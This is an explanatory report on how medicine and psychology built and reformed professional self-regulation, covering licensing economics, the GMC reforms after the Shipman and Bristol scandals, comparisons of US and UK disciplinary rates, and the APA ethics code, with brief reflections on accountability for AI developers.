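# How professions built self-regulation after scandals, and what it suggests for AI developers

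## What is professional self-regulation for?

Under professional self-regulation, the members of an occupation set its standards, decide who may enter it and discipline those who break its rules. Doctors, lawyers, psychologists, accountants and engineers all work under some version of this. *The Medical Profession and Self-Regulation* (Cruess and Cruess 2005) dates the modern form to the middle of the nineteenth century, when licensing laws appeared. It has since become common in the United States, where *Foxes at the Henhouse* (Allensworth 2017) counted 1,790 state licensing boards and cited an estimate that 29 percent of workers held a licence in 2008. *Why Professional Licensing Doesn't Work*, Vanderbilt Law School's summary of Allensworth's later book, puts the share nearer 20 percent. AI companies now raise a question that medicine raised long before them, which is who can check the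 work of people who know far more about it than the public they serve.

### The parts of the system

This report uses "profession" to mean an occupation that claims expert knowledge outsiders cannot easily judge and has some power to set its own rules. The Australian Council of Professions' *What is a Profession?* (2003) also requires members to adhere to ethical standards and use their skills in the interest of others, and it includes a code of ethics in the definition. Professions like to describe themselves this way, but this report leaves service to others out of its definition because whether members do serve others is better treated as a question to investigate.

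A surgeon first trains at a school that the profession has accredited, then must get a licence, the legal permission required to do the work. Certification, a voluntary mark of competence, is weaker because people without it may still practise. Some laws are weaker still and protect only a title, so that anyone may keep a client's books but only some people may call themselves accountants. A licensing board grants and removes licences. It is usually created by statute, and most of its members are practitioners. Members from outside the profession are called lay members.

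Once in practice, the surgeon must follow a code of ethics, which covers dealings with patients and colleagues, and undergo peer review, in which others in the same field examine the work. In an external audit, by contrast, an outside party gives a stated opinion against a stated standard. If something goes badly wrong, the board can warn, suspend or strike off the surgeon, and the case leaves a disciplinary record that later employers and patients can consult. The patient can also sue for malpractice, which is legal liability for falling below the standard of care that the profession accepts, so the surgeon's colleagues set much of the standard used in court.

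### Why clients cannot simply shop around

Most sellers aren't regulated this way, because most buyers can look after themselves. *Uncertainty and the Welfare Economics of Medical Care* (Arrow, 1963) explains why patients can't. Patients often don't know what a treatment will do for them, and because recovery is unpredictable, they may not know afterwards what it did. Car buyers also know little about how engines are made, but they can tell whether the car gets them to work. Few patients have the same serious illness often enough to compare surgeons from experience. Clients buying any kind of advice have a further problem, because they can't value the information properly without already having it.

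Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, showed what this kind of ignorance can do to a whole market. Here is a version with practitioners in place of Akerlof's used cars. Suppose half the practitioners in a field give service worth 100 to a client and half give service worth 20. Clients know the proportions but can't tell who is who, so the most they will pay is the average:

½ × 100 + ½ × 20 = 60

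Good service costs 80 to provide. At a price of 60, a good practitioner loses 20 on every client and leaves the market. Clients who realize this now expect service worth 20 and will pay no more than that. Bad practitioners, whose costs are, say, 10, stay in business. Some clients would have paid 90 for good service, and good practitioners would have provided it at that price, but those sales don't take place.

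The market collapses more completely in Akerlof's own model. Car quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. Owners value a car at its quality, and buyers at one and a half times its quality. At any price *p* below 2, only owners of cars worth less than *p* will sell, so the average car on offer has quality *p*/2. A buyer values that average car at only three-quarters of *p*. No car changes hands at any price, even though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

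Clients judge practitioners by the profession's average, so most of the reward for one practitioner's better work goes to the group. A good practitioner can't easily change this alone. Something has to raise the average or help clients tell who does better work.

If a share *q* of practitioners is good, clients will pay 20 + 80*q*. Good practitioners stay only when that price is at least 80, so *q* must be at least three-quarters. If there are 50 good and 50 bad practitioners, a board could admit 16 of the bad ones and the good would still make up 50 of the remaining 66, or about 76%. In this toy market, at least, fairly sloppy screening can keep good practitioners in business.

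Akerlof lists licensing, with doctors, lawyers and barbers as examples, alongside other remedies such as guarantees and brand names. Guarantees work well for a washing machine but badly for an operation. The medical equivalent, as Arrow describes it, would be to pay doctors by results, which would expose them to risks that they may well not want and that no insurance market covers. Patients rely on trust instead. They delegate decisions to the doctor, and the doctor avoids appearing to maximise income. Arrow thought this explained some customs that would be odd in an ordinary business, such as the near absence of advertising and open price competition among physicians.

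Trust needs some support. Arrow described three ways a state could handle entry to an occupation: license it, certify the qualified without excluding anyone, or leave buyers to choose for themselves. The best option depends on how hard it is for buyers to choose unaided and how much a mistake would harm them. Arrow judged that society clearly found the third option intolerable for medicine. As far as Arrow could tell, nobody had seriously discussed certification.

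So the lemons problem is a reason to do something, but not a reason to choose licensing in particular. Metzger, in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, modelled such markets and found that a minimum quality standard may or may not leave society better off, so a lemons problem cannot justify licensing by itself. Arrow's paper gives some of the reasons for doubt. Licensing restricts supply and raises prices. It removes the cheaper grades of service, so the client in the example who would have settled for the 20-point service at a price of 15 now gets nothing. It also reserves simple jobs for expensive people. Arrow's example was immunisation, which might not need a doctor. And as the economist Reuben Kessel pointed out to Arrow, a licence certifies a person's training, not how well that person performs as medicine changes. Four decades later, Cruess and Cruess likewise objected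 that a certificate earned in youth cannot show that someone will stay competent for a whole career.

### The bargain with the state

A government could do the screening, but officials would have much the same trouble judging doctors as patients do. Cruess and Cruess report that early twentieth-century students of medicine expected outside regulators to struggle with the complexity of the subject, and believed that the profession could be trusted to regulate itself.

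The result was what *The Future of the Professions* (Susskind and Susskind, 2018) calls the "grand bargain". The state gives the profession autonomy and a protected market, often excluding everyone else. In return, the profession agrees to control who may practise. *Why is UK medicine no longer a self-regulating profession?* (Dixon-Woods, Yeung and Bosk, 2011) describes British medicine's side of the bargain more precisely, as a commitment to act as a reliable guarantor of each member's competence and conduct.

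In the worked example, the market survives if three-quarters of practitioners are good, but a guarantee of each member's conduct fails the first time a profession knowingly lets one dangerous doctor keep practising. Dixon-Woods and colleagues think the British system was good enough to make most doctors good but had no adequate way of dealing with the few who were not.

Cruess and Cruess call this bargain an unwritten social contract, but the powers medicine received under it are legal ones, and the legislatures that delegated them can take them back. *Sycophantry Masquerading as Bargains*, an Overcoming Bias blog post replying to the Susskinds' account, objects that the public gives up something concrete and valuable for something vague and very hard to check. The objection is fair, but the vagueness comes from the original problem. If the public could easily check what it was getting, it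 would have little need for the arrangement.

The standing worry about self-regulation is capture, the use of rules or a regulator to serve the regulated group at the public's expense. George Bernard Shaw called the professions "conspiracies against the laity", and Akerlof warned that institutions that reduce uncertainty about quality also concentrate power. In the toy market, once clients trust that every remaining practitioner is good, the price can rise from 80 towards 100, and it will rise further the fewer practitioners the board admits. Those who decide how many to admit also collect the higher price, so they have a motive to restrict entry. Arrow doubted that this motive explained medical licensing. He argued that doctors would naturally welcome limits on entry but could not have obtained them without public pressure from some deeper cause. Both accounts can be true of the same rule,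 because an exam that screens out quacks also screens out competitors, so we have to look at what boards do with their power. After hundreds of hours in board meetings, Allensworth largely sided with the critics.

### Who writes, who judges, who can overrule

How much room there is for capture depends a good deal on the design of the regulator. Four arrangements recur.

| Arrangement | Who writes the rules | Who judges members | Who can overrule |
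|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary association | The association | The association | Usually no regulator; an expelled member may go on working |
| Practitioner-run statutory board | The board, within its statute | The board | The state, if it chooses to supervise; otherwise only courts and lawmakers |
| Supervised self-regulatory organisation (SRO) | The industry body, subject to a government agency | The industry body | The agency |
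| Independent regulator | A body that practitioners do not control | That body or a tribunal | Courts and lawmakers |

A voluntary association cannot enforce its code, however good, against someone who resigns. Some associations try to make up for this by inviting scrutiny. In Australia, the National Alliance of Self Regulating Health Professions (NASRHP, 2024) has proposed national standards for self-regulating health professions. An independent body would apply them and decide which associations were fit to accredit practitioners.

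American professions usually regulate themselves through statutory boards. Allensworth found that the law requires 1,515 of the 1,790 boards (85 percent) to have a majority of active practitioners from the occupation they regulate. About 78 percent can write rules. Practitioners have even more control in practice, because lay seats are often empty and some boards don't let lay members vote.

The US Supreme Court's *North Carolina Bd. of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015) concerned one such board, on which practising dentists had to hold six of the eight seats. Dentists had complained that non-dentists were whitening teeth for less money. Although North Carolina's statute did not mention teeth whitening, the board sent out at least 47 cease-and-desist letters, many of them warning that unlicensed dentistry was a crime, and the cheaper providers stopped offering the service in the state. No elected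 or politically accountable official had made these decisions. When the Federal Trade Commission brought a case, the board claimed the states' immunity from competition law, but the Court rejected the claim.

The ruling is useful beyond dentistry because it partly defines "supervision". A supervisor must examine the substance of a decision, must have the power to veto or change it, and must not be an active participant in the market. The possibility that someone could step in is not enough. States may still let practitioners control boards, but without supervision those boards are subject to competition law like any other group of competitors acting together.

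A self-regulatory organisation (SRO) is an industry-funded body that makes and enforces binding rules for member firms under a government agency's supervision. The leading example is in the American securities industry, where FINRA, the largest SRO, oversees brokerage firms. Membership is compulsory for broker-dealers, according to a 2004 Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) release in the Federal Register, and the organisation sets standards and examines its members. The SEC says in the same release that any body that both regulates its members and serves their commercial interests has an inherent conflict of interest.

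Federal law addresses that conflict by placing the SEC above the SRO. Under the US Code's *Registration, responsibilities, and oversight of self-regulatory organizations*, an SRO that wants to change a rule files the change with the SEC, which publishes it, takes comments, and then has 45 days to approve it, reject it or open proceedings. The SEC can extend the deadline, but if it misses it, the change counts as approved. Some changes, including those to fees, take effect on filing, and the SEC then has 60 days to suspend them. Regulators can also review and overturn an SRO's disciplinary decisions, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 15, §78s*, a plain-language summary of the statute. As written, this system is much closer to what the Supreme Court asked for than anything the North Carolina dentists faced, but it depends on the agency having enough staff and knowledge to reject bad changes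 in time.

An independent regulator takes control away from practitioners. British medicine has moved in this direction. The Canadian medical journal CMAJ reported that doctors no longer outnumber lay members on the General Medical Council, which regulates them. Allensworth would have American states consider the more drastic step of abolishing the boards and making the decisions themselves. Both approaches face the old difficulty that whoever regulates medicine still needs advice from practitioners who understand it.

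### Persons and companies

Nearly all of this machinery applies to individuals. Allensworth left business licences out of the count of 1,790 boards partly because they do not attach to an individual. The professions also focus on the individual. A particular doctor advises a particular patient and can lose their own licence.

AI reaches the public differently. A frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable AI models, employs large teams to gather data and to train and test the model, and executives decide when to release it. Users deal with the product and never meet any of these people. When a model gives someone dangerous advice, there may be no single practitioner whose judgement failed, and striking one engineer off a register would not change the company or the model. Arrow's account of trust also fits AI awkwardly. Patients trust doctors partly because doctors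 are not supposed to maximise profit, whereas an AI engineer works for a company that may be maximising profit.

The lemons problem applies reasonably well to AI, since buyers can't readily judge how safe AI systems are. The bargain, in which a profession vouches for each of its members, is harder to apply. Those members can be firms, as with broker-dealers, but a body built on the medical model would first have to decide which of the many people behind an AI system it was vouching for.

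## How did doctors gain the power to discipline themselves, and why did Britain end it?

*Healthcare scandals and the failings of doctors* (Mannion, Davies and colleagues, 2019) traces the modern structures of Britain's medical profession to a provincial society founded in 1832, which became the British Medical Association in 1855. The profession began to vouch formally for its members under the Medical Act of 1858, which created what became the General Medical Council (GMC). The GMC kept a register of qualified doctors and could strike names off it.

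Many doctors had wanted Parliament to outlaw unqualified practice, but the Act didn't ban it. Unqualified healers could still treat patients as long as they didn't pose as registered doctors, but only registered doctors could hold public medical posts. Of the three options Arrow later described, this system was closer to certification than to licensing.

### Rivals before scandals

American doctors targeted their rivals more openly. The American Medical Association (AMA) adopted a code of ethics at its founding in 1847, when most states had weak licensing laws or none. "Regular" doctors, those with orthodox training, were losing patients to botanical healers and to homeopaths, who gave extremely diluted remedies. The code barred regular doctors from consulting with anyone whose practice rested on "an exclusive dogma", so they could not join a homeopath at the bedside even if the patient wanted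 both opinions.

The AMA had a reasonable argument for the ban, since homeopathic remedies don't work. But regular doctors in 1847 were still bleeding patients and dosing them with mercury, so some patients were probably better off with a homeopath, whose treatments had little effect. The ban also hurt competitors' reputations, because a healer who couldn't call in a respected colleague for a hard case looked second-rate. The AMA dropped it in 1903. By then regular doctors in many states had allied with their old rivals to get licensing laws passed.

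One of those laws reached the US Supreme Court in *Dent v. West Virginia* (1889). West Virginia required doctors to have a degree from a reputable college, ten years of practice in the state, or a pass in an examination. Frank Dent had a diploma from a college of "eclectic" medicine, a rival school that favoured plant remedies. The state board of health rejected it, Dent went on practising, and a court fined him. The Supreme Court upheld the law unanimously. It reasoned that few patients can judge a doctor's skill, the same argument Arrow made more than seventy years later.

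Medical schools came next. The AMA was already grading them when the Carnegie Foundation sent Abraham Flexner, an educator with no medical degree, to inspect all 155 in the United States and Canada. The Flexner Report (1910) described many schools that ran for profit, had hardly any laboratories and admitted almost anyone who could pay. Flexner wanted to keep 31. The number of American schools had peaked at around 160 a few years earlier and was already falling as states raised their requirements. By the early 1920s about 80 were left.

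Seven of the schools had trained Black doctors. Flexner thought only two of them, Howard and Meharry, were worth keeping, and by 1923 the other five had closed. Most other schools admitted few Black students or none, so the closures left Black Americans with few ways into medicine. Flexner also argued that Black doctors should concentrate on hygiene among Black patients, partly to protect white neighbours from infection. The reform very likely saved lives by improving training, but it also restricted who could become a doctor.

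No great scandal set off any of these changes. Doctors wanted higher standing and fewer competitors, and they had good reason to think much of the competition was dangerous.

### A system for good doctors

Doctors rarely used their power to discipline one another. The GMC could strike off a doctor for serious professional misconduct, but Mannion and colleagues report that these cases usually involved sexual misconduct, and that the council was reluctant to pursue incompetence until the 1980s. Professional codes even treated questioning a fellow doctor's skill as misconduct.

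American boards were no more active. Law and Hansen (2009), in *Medical Licensing Board Characteristics and Physician Discipline*, cite figures showing that state boards disciplined about six in every 10,000 licensed doctors a year in the mid-1960s. The rate was only 14 in every 10,000 in 1981. It then rose eightfold by the mid-1990s, after a wave of malpractice suits and under pressure from consumer groups and the press.

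Dixon-Woods and colleagues call the British arrangement "collegial" and explain both why it often worked and why it failed. Most doctors care what other doctors think of them, so a quiet word from a colleague is often enough to correct them without a formal record or hearing. It has no effect on doctors who are unwilling or unable to improve, or who don't care. The National Health Service (NHS) did not make up for this gap because its own administrative systems were weak.

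Colleagues also had reasons to keep quiet. Doctors need one another for referrals, advice and cover, and Mannion et al. quote the view that monitoring one another conflicted with the need to cooperate. Staff who complained risked being ostracised and, because the NHS is by far the largest employer, damaging their careers.

### Bristol and Shipman

At the Bristol Royal Infirmary, two heart surgeons kept operating on small children despite poor results. Mannion and colleagues attribute up to 35 deaths to their incompetence. Other doctors were well placed to see the failure, and an anaesthetist at the hospital had spent years collecting figures and trying to get someone to act. In 1998, after the operations had stopped, the GMC struck off one of the surgeons and the hospital's chief executive, who was also a doctor, and restricted the other surgeon's practice.

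Harold Shipman, a family doctor, murdered about 250 patients between 1972 and 1998. In 1976 a court convicted him of forging prescriptions to obtain an opioid, and the GMC sent him a warning letter but took no further action. It removed him from the register only after his murder convictions in 2000.

The government set up the Shipman Inquiry, whose fifth report, in 2004, examined the GMC. According to *Doctors Playing Lawyers* (Allensworth and Gallagher, 2024), a comparison of British and American discipline, the inquiry's main finding was that the GMC put fair treatment of the doctor ahead of protecting patients wherever its procedures left room for discretion. The inquiry called for explicit standards for every stage of a case and a separate body to judge the serious ones.

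Even an excellent disciplinary body probably wouldn't have caught Shipman early. His patients liked and trusted him. In 1998, doctors at a neighbouring practice told the coroner they were worried about the death rate among his patients, but the first police investigation found nothing. The failures were mainly in death certification and policing, yet the case did more than any other to end doctors' self-regulation.

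Dixon-Woods and colleagues argue that the scandals alone can't explain why reform came when it did, because the weakness in doctors' self-regulation had existed since the nineteenth century. In their account, by the 1990s the public was less deferential, organised critics could make themselves heard, and governments already wanted more managerial control over doctors. The scandals pushed critics and governments to act and gave them a justification.

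### How a British case now runs

Suppose a patient complains that a surgeon hid a mistake and altered the notes. The GMC still writes the standards that the surgeon may have broken, but lay members now hold half the seats on its council. Doctors used to elect their representatives on the council. Now the Privy Council, a formal body of advisers to the Crown, appoints the members after open competition.

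GMC staff investigate and pass the evidence to two case examiners, who must agree on a decision. At most one examiner may be a doctor. They can close the case, issue a warning, or accept the surgeon's undertaking to change part of their practice. If the allegation is serious enough, they send it to the Medical Practitioners Tribunal Service (MPTS), which the GMC funds but which makes its own decisions.

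The MPTS draws each panel of three from a pool of about 300 trained and paid members. A panel usually has a legally qualified chair, a lay member and a doctor, but this isn't guaranteed. In one case that Allensworth and Gallagher follow, three of the six panels had two doctors.

The hearing has three stages. The panel first decides what happened, using the civil standard of proof, so the GMC must show that its account is more likely true than not. The panel then decides whether the surgeon's fitness to practise is impaired today. A surgeon who made a clumsy error and has since retrained may be found fit, while one who is still lying about the notes probably won't be. If the panel finds impairment, it can impose conditions, suspend the surgeon for up to a year, or erase the surgeon's name from the register.

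Published guidance tells the panel how to choose. It lists the factors that make a case better or worse and gives the normal result for some kinds of misconduct, such as erasure for possessing sexual images of children. A court can overturn a decision that ignores the guidance.

The surgeon can appeal. The Professional Standards Authority (PSA), which oversees the health regulators, also reviews the tribunal's decisions and can challenge one it finds too lenient. American courts, by contrast, can throw out a board's penalty but can't make it tougher.

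The right to seek a harsher penalty doesn't ensure that the regulator gets one. Capsticks' *Professional Standards Authority update* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes a consultant whom a tribunal had suspended for eight months. The GMC and the PSA both wanted the consultant erased from the medical register. A High Court judge found two more allegations proved but only raised the suspension to twelve months, and in 2026 the Court of Appeal kept it at that length.

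A separate tribunal can protect doctors from an overzealous regulator as well as patients from a lax one. The GMC went too far in the case of a trainee paediatrician who was convicted of manslaughter after a six-year-old boy died in a badly run hospital unit. The tribunal took the hospital's failings into account and suspended the doctor for a year, but the GMC appealed to have the doctor struck off. Judges agreed with the GMC in January 2018, holding that the tribunal could not take a milder view of the doctor's guilt than the jury had, according to Crimeline's case report *Bawa-Garba v General Medical Council*. The Court of Appeal restored the suspension that August.

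Discipline deals with doctors after something has gone wrong, but since 2012 British doctors have also had to revalidate, normally every five years, to keep their licence to practise. Each doctor has a yearly appraisal and collects feedback from patients and colleagues. A senior doctor, usually at the same organisation, then makes a recommendation to the GMC. This partly answers the old objection that a qualification earned in youth is weak evidence of a doctor's competence at sixty. It still relies on doctors judging doctors, and a popular, well-organised doctor like Shipman might have passed easily.

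### An American case

In a typical American state, one doctor advises whether to investigate a complaint, and another doctor, or a panel made up mostly of doctors, advises whether to bring charges. The board's lawyer then tries to negotiate a settlement. If that fails, the case goes to a hearing where practising doctors usually form the majority. They are volunteers who take a few days off work to serve.

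Tight funding makes this system slower and more lenient. Most boards depend on licence fees, and board members have little reason to raise fees that they pay themselves. A poorly funded board waits for complaints and settles when it can. Allensworth and Gallagher cite research that only about 2 percent of complaints against doctors lead to public discipline. That figure alone is weak evidence of leniency, because many complaints have no merit. But boards send about eight private letters for every public action, which suggests that they find many complaints credible and still handle them privately.

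Allensworth and Gallagher describe a 2019 hearing in Tennessee. Five years earlier, the board had put a doctor on probation after state charges of dealing drugs, and had taken away the right to prescribe controlled substances. While on probation, the doctor sold prescriptions in a colleague's name for $300 in cash, first using pre-signed forms and then forging the signature when those ran out. Two federal convictions followed. The panel member who led the discussion was on their second day and had received two hours of orientation. The member said "I hope I'm a good judge of a heart" and judged the doctor's to be good. The panel gave the licence back with fewer restrictions than before. Nobody had told the panel about an earlier disciplinary case in North Carolina, although it was on the public record.

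The British case concerns a doctor who gave a friend an opioid and a sedative. The friend died that night. A jury acquitted the doctor of homicide, but the doctor was guilty of drug offences. In 2017 a tribunal suspended the doctor, accepting that some surgical sedatives at the doctor's home had come from work by accident. The GMC later learned that the vials came from several batches, which suggested repeated theft. It reopened the case, and in 2020 a new panel erased the doctor from the register. Both cases were chosen to make a point, but the comparison is useful because the British panel had much better information.

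### Are British tribunals really harsher?

To test this more widely, Allensworth and Gallagher coded public discipline by Tennessee's medical board from 2016 to 2020 and the MPTS's decisions from 2019 and 2020. They counted a penalty as severe if it stopped the doctor from practising, even temporarily. This included suspension, erasure, revocation, retirement and surrender of a licence. They counted fines, reprimands, compulsory courses and conditions on practice as modest.

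| | Modest | Severe | Total | Share severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennessee, 2016–2020 | 115 | 149 | 264 | 56% |
| United Kingdom, 2019–2020 | 26 | 192 | 218 | 88% |

The gap is far too large to be chance. If anything, the coding makes Tennessee look stricter than it is, since a doctor who quietly hands in a licence counts the same as one whom a British tribunal erases after a public hearing. On the other hand, the comparison treats erasure as effectively permanent, which isn't quite right. *The outcome of applications for restoration to the Medical Register* (Milroy, David and Ellson, 2020) found that 76 erased doctors applied to return between 2012 and mid-2020, and tribunals let 23 of them back.

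A bigger problem is which cases get into the table. British case examiners deal with many minor cases before they reach a tribunal. Tennessee's public list includes reprimands and fines that might never have reached a British hearing. Imagine that each place has 100 guilty doctors, that 56 of them deserve a severe penalty, and that both systems treat every doctor exactly alike. Tennessee lists all 100, so its share of severe penalties is 56 percent. Now suppose the British case examiners settle 36 of the 44 minor cases early. The tribunal sees 64 doctors, and its share is:

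56 ÷ 64 ≈ 88%

So sorting alone could produce the whole gap, but it probably doesn't, because American boards also sort cases when they send private letters. The gap also appears within types of misconduct. For sexual misconduct, where few proven cases are trivial, Tennessee imposed severe penalties in 67 percent of cases and Britain in 95 percent. For fraud, the figures were 63 and 89 percent. The one exception was doctors' own drug and alcohol misuse, where Tennessee was harsher, but that comparison is based on only 15 cases. The paper also describes all eight Tennessee penalties as conditions on practice, which its own scheme would count as modest.

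*Two nations separated by a common goal* (Gallagher and Allensworth, 2025) repeated the comparison with 25,726 cases from 2014 to 2023. American boards imposed severe penalties in 28 percent of their cases, and the MPTS did so in 83 percent. This addresses the concern that Tennessee is unusual, but extra cases can't fix the sorting problem.

Tennessee also took serious public action against a larger share of all its doctors than Britain did. Allensworth and Gallagher think Tennessee has more misconduct, because American doctors can profit from selling prescriptions or needless surgery and the state has an opioid crisis. That is plausible, but nobody has measured it. The safest conclusion is that a doctor whom a British tribunal finds guilty of serious misconduct is more likely to stop practising. Neither study shows how many patients were spared harm.

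### What makes a board act?

American boards also discipline doctors at very different rates. In *Ranking of the Rate of State Medical Boards' Serious Disciplinary Actions, 2021-2023*, a report for the consumer group Public Citizen, Oshel and Steinbrook (2024) used records from a national data bank to count actions that clearly limited a doctor's ability to practise. Ohio took 1.82 such actions a year per 1,000 licensed doctors, while neighbouring Indiana took 0.17. The national rate was 0.81, down from 0.92 in 2019–2021.

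Public Citizen treats a high discipline rate as a sign of a good board because it assumes that doctors are much the same everywhere. Allensworth and Gallagher have to assume that doctors differ from place to place to explain why Tennessee disciplines more of its doctors than Britain does. Either could be right, but we can't tell from discipline rates without knowing how many doctors deserved discipline. Still, Ohio's rate is nearly eleven times Indiana's, and it's hard to believe that differences between their doctors explain a gap that large.

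Some of the variation may come from bad record-keeping. Public Citizen counted no serious actions by Pennsylvania's main medical board in 2023, but the Pennsylvania Department of State lists 5 revocations and 17 suspensions by that board that year. Some of these may involve people other than doctors, but it seems more likely that the board's reports didn't reach the data bank than that it took no serious action against doctors all year.

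To find what led boards to discipline more, Law and Hansen compared each of 65 boards with itself at four points between 1993 and 2003, so that lasting differences between states would not distort the result. Boards took more disciplinary actions when they gained staff relative to the number of doctors. Boards that became independent also took more, by about 1.7 a year per 1,000 doctors, or nearly a quarter of the average. (Law and Hansen's count includes reprimands, so it is much higher than Public Citizen's.) The share of lay members made no detectable difference.

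An "independent" board here is one that no other state department supervises, though it may still be run by doctors. The result therefore counts somewhat against the idea that more political supervision would make doctor-run boards tougher. The evidence is fairly weak, because it depends on a small number of boards that changed status, and independence increased restrictions on licences but not removals.

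No board in the data had a lay majority, so the finding on lay members doesn't count against the British model. On most boards, lay members held between 10 and 30 percent of the seats. Law and Hansen point out that boards usually want near-unanimity, which could give even a few lay members some influence, and an earlier study covering 1960 to 1977 found that lay members increased discipline. But Law and Hansen's results suggest that adding one or two lay members to a board with no money for investigators won't achieve much.

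### Can only doctors judge doctors?

Defenders of self-regulation say that outsiders can't tell a doctor's mistake from bad luck. A surgeon with a high death rate may be incompetent, or may be taking the sickest patients. Allensworth and Gallagher reply that a mixed panel still includes a doctor and that either side can call expert witnesses. They add that most cases aren't technical. For example, a person with no medical training can see that a doctor shouldn't trade prescriptions for sex. In their view, practitioner boards usually lack skill in weighing evidence and applying rules.

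The reply works very well for dishonesty and abuse but less well for competence cases, which boards rarely take up. Bristol was a competence case, and judging it required an understanding of heart surgery. Plenty of people at the hospital had that understanding, yet the operations continued. American board members have told researchers that they struggle to say how many negligent acts add up to incompetence. Judging competence requires medical knowledge, but the doctors who supply it don't need to control the verdict.

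The British system has its own drawbacks. Lawyers, training and public hearings are expensive, and Allensworth and Gallagher suggest that each American state would need a single tribunal for all its professions to afford them. Tribunals can also suspend a doctor immediately, before any appeal. According to *The Interaction Between Punitive and Protective Suspension Orders for UK Doctors*, this may put doctors off appealing even when they have good grounds.

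A better tribunal also doesn't help much if the wrong doctors reach it. British employers have referred ethnic minority doctors and doctors who trained abroad to the GMC disproportionately often. Fitness to Practise News' *GMC reports progress in reducing BAME disproportionate referrals* (2026) gives GMC data showing the disparity has fallen by 57 percent. Meanwhile, some dangerous doctors still go unnoticed for years. In 2017 a court jailed the breast surgeon Ian Paterson, whose needless operations had harmed more than 500 women, according to Mannion and colleagues.

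### The rules are changing again

In March 2026 the UK government published a draft order that would repeal most of the Medical Act 1983, the law that now governs the GMC. The GMC (2026) expected the order to go before the UK's legislatures in the autumn. Instead, ministers revised it and asked for views again through the Department of Health and Social Care's *Reconsultation on reforming the General Medical Council's legislative framework* (2026), which opened on 3 December and runs until February 2027.

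Doctors may have lost control of the GMC, but they still lobby over it. *Reforming the GMC*, a briefing from Medical Protection, which defends doctors, describes a joint letter in which 32 medical bodies urged the government to keep certain protections in the disciplinary process, and the government heeded them. Surgeons remain unhappy. *The GMC Reforms* (2026), from the Confederation of British Surgery, a surgeons' trade union, calls the plans an echo chamber that puts both patients and surgeons at risk.

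The PSA (2026) welcomed the second consultation, which contains proposals on who oversees disciplinary decisions, including those that case examiners make without a public hearing. The PSA can already ask for a revision of case examiners' decisions about physician associates and anaesthesia associates, who work alongside doctors and whom the GMC also regulates.

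## What did psychology's code of ethics prevent, and what did it fail to prevent?

American psychologists wrote their code of ethics with unusual care, so its history is a fair test of how much good drafting can achieve. The American Psychological Association (APA), a voluntary association founded in 1892, had no written code for its first sixty years. After the Second World War, many psychologists left the laboratory to treat patients or advise employers, and informal understandings among professors no longer covered their work.

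### Rules from members' dilemmas

In the late 1940s an APA committee wrote to all of the association's roughly 7,500 members, asking each to describe a real situation that had required an ethical decision. Nicholas Hobbs, who led much of the work, wanted "a code that could be lived". The committee received more than 1,000 descriptions, sorted them by subject, drafted rules based on them, and published the drafts for comment in 1951. The association approved the code in 1952 and published it in 1953, with many of the incidents printed beside the rules.

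A few experts write most professional codes. The AMA's 1847 code, for instance, took much of its wording from a treatise by an English physician, Thomas Percival. Experts can keep a code short and consistent, but they have to guess which problems will come up. A rule like "keep clients' secrets" is easy to write, but a psychologist whose client has just threatened to hurt someone needs to know whether it still holds. A committee that has collected many such cases has to answer that question.

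The incident method could only capture dilemmas that psychologists noticed and were willing to admit, because the APA asked them and not their clients or research subjects. It also gave little help when two good rules conflicted. When Canadian psychologists replaced the American code with their own in 1986, they ranked their principles to show which should normally give way. AI companies face similar choices when they write codes for their models.

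### Where the code had some force

Like any voluntary association, the APA can't stop an expelled member from practising. State law filled part of this gap. Connecticut passed the first law regulating psychologists in 1945, and by 1977 every state had one. Some doctors fought these laws because they wanted psychotherapy to stay a medical treatment.

Several states then adopted the APA's rules. *Section 2936* of the California Business and Professions Code requires the licensing board to use the APA code as the accepted standard of care in exams and disciplinary cases. In Georgia, *Rule 510-4-.02* reproduces the APA's standards, including the duty to cooperate with the APA's ethics investigations. A psychologist can therefore lose their licence for violating a private association's code, at least in states that adopt it.

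The best evidence that the code prevented harm probably concerns sex with clients, which the APA explicitly banned in 1977. In a survey that Jean Holroyd and Annette Brodsky published that year, about 12 percent of male therapists and 3 percent of female therapists admitted erotic contact with a patient. In a 1989 survey by Debra Borys and Kenneth Pope, fewer than 1 percent of either sex reported sexual contact with a current client. But during the 1980s patients were also suing therapists, some states made the conduct a crime, and therapists had more reason to lie on questionnaires. Abuse probably fell, but nobody can tell how much of the fall was due to the code.

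The rules also changed how psychologists did research. In 1961 and 1962 Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale, told volunteers that they were helping with a study of memory and ordered them to give another person electric shocks. The shocks were fake, but the volunteers didn't know that. In the best-known version, 26 of 40 continued to the last switch, marked 450 volts, many of them sweating and trembling. The psychologist Diana Baumrind objected in 1964 that Milgram had abused the volunteers' trust and might have done them lasting harm. Milgram replied that 84 percent said in a follow-up survey that they were glad to have taken part.

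The APA again consulted its members, collected thousands of descriptions of research problems, and in 1973 published principles for experiments on people. The principles still allowed deception, but only when the study justified it and no method without deception would work, and researchers had to explain the deception afterwards. Later versions of the code prohibit deceiving people about research likely to cause pain or severe distress. The APA also kept a standing committee on protecting participants, and in 1990 it widened the committee's remit to research standards in general (Blanck, 1991).

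These rules had an effect. When Jerry Burger repeated Milgram's experiment for a 2009 paper, he stopped the sessions at 150 volts and screened out vulnerable volunteers. But again the code wasn't the only restraint. Since 1974, federal law has required ethics boards to review much of the research on people. Congress acted mainly because of the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors had left Black men with syphilis untreated. A university board can stop an experiment, which makes it harder for a psychologist to ignore than the APA.

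### The interrogations

After the September 11 attacks, the CIA hired two psychologists, James Mitchell and Bruce Jessen, who designed interrogations that included waterboarding. Military psychologists advised interrogators at the Guantánamo Bay prison.

The American Psychological Association finished revising its *Ethics Code* in 2002. Under the old version, psychologists whose duties under the code conflicted with the law had to make their commitment to the code known and try to resolve the conflict. The new Standard 1.02 added that if this failed, they "may adhere to the requirements of the law". This was in tension with the code's introduction, under which psychologists were to meet the code's standard wherever it was higher than the law's. The two passages are compatible if the law merely permits something cruel, because a psychologist can refuse without breaking it. But if a lawful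 order required cruelty, the new standard let the psychologist obey. The 2002 introduction mentioned human rights in discussing such conflicts, but Standard 1.02 did not, and only the numbered standards were enforceable.

In 2005 an APA task force on national security met for a weekend. Six of its nine voting members had ties to the military or intelligence agencies. The task force agreed that psychologists must not take part in torture but could properly advise interrogators, and the APA's board adopted its report within days, without waiting for the association's elected council. The government's lawyers had been defining torture very narrowly, which weakened the ban.

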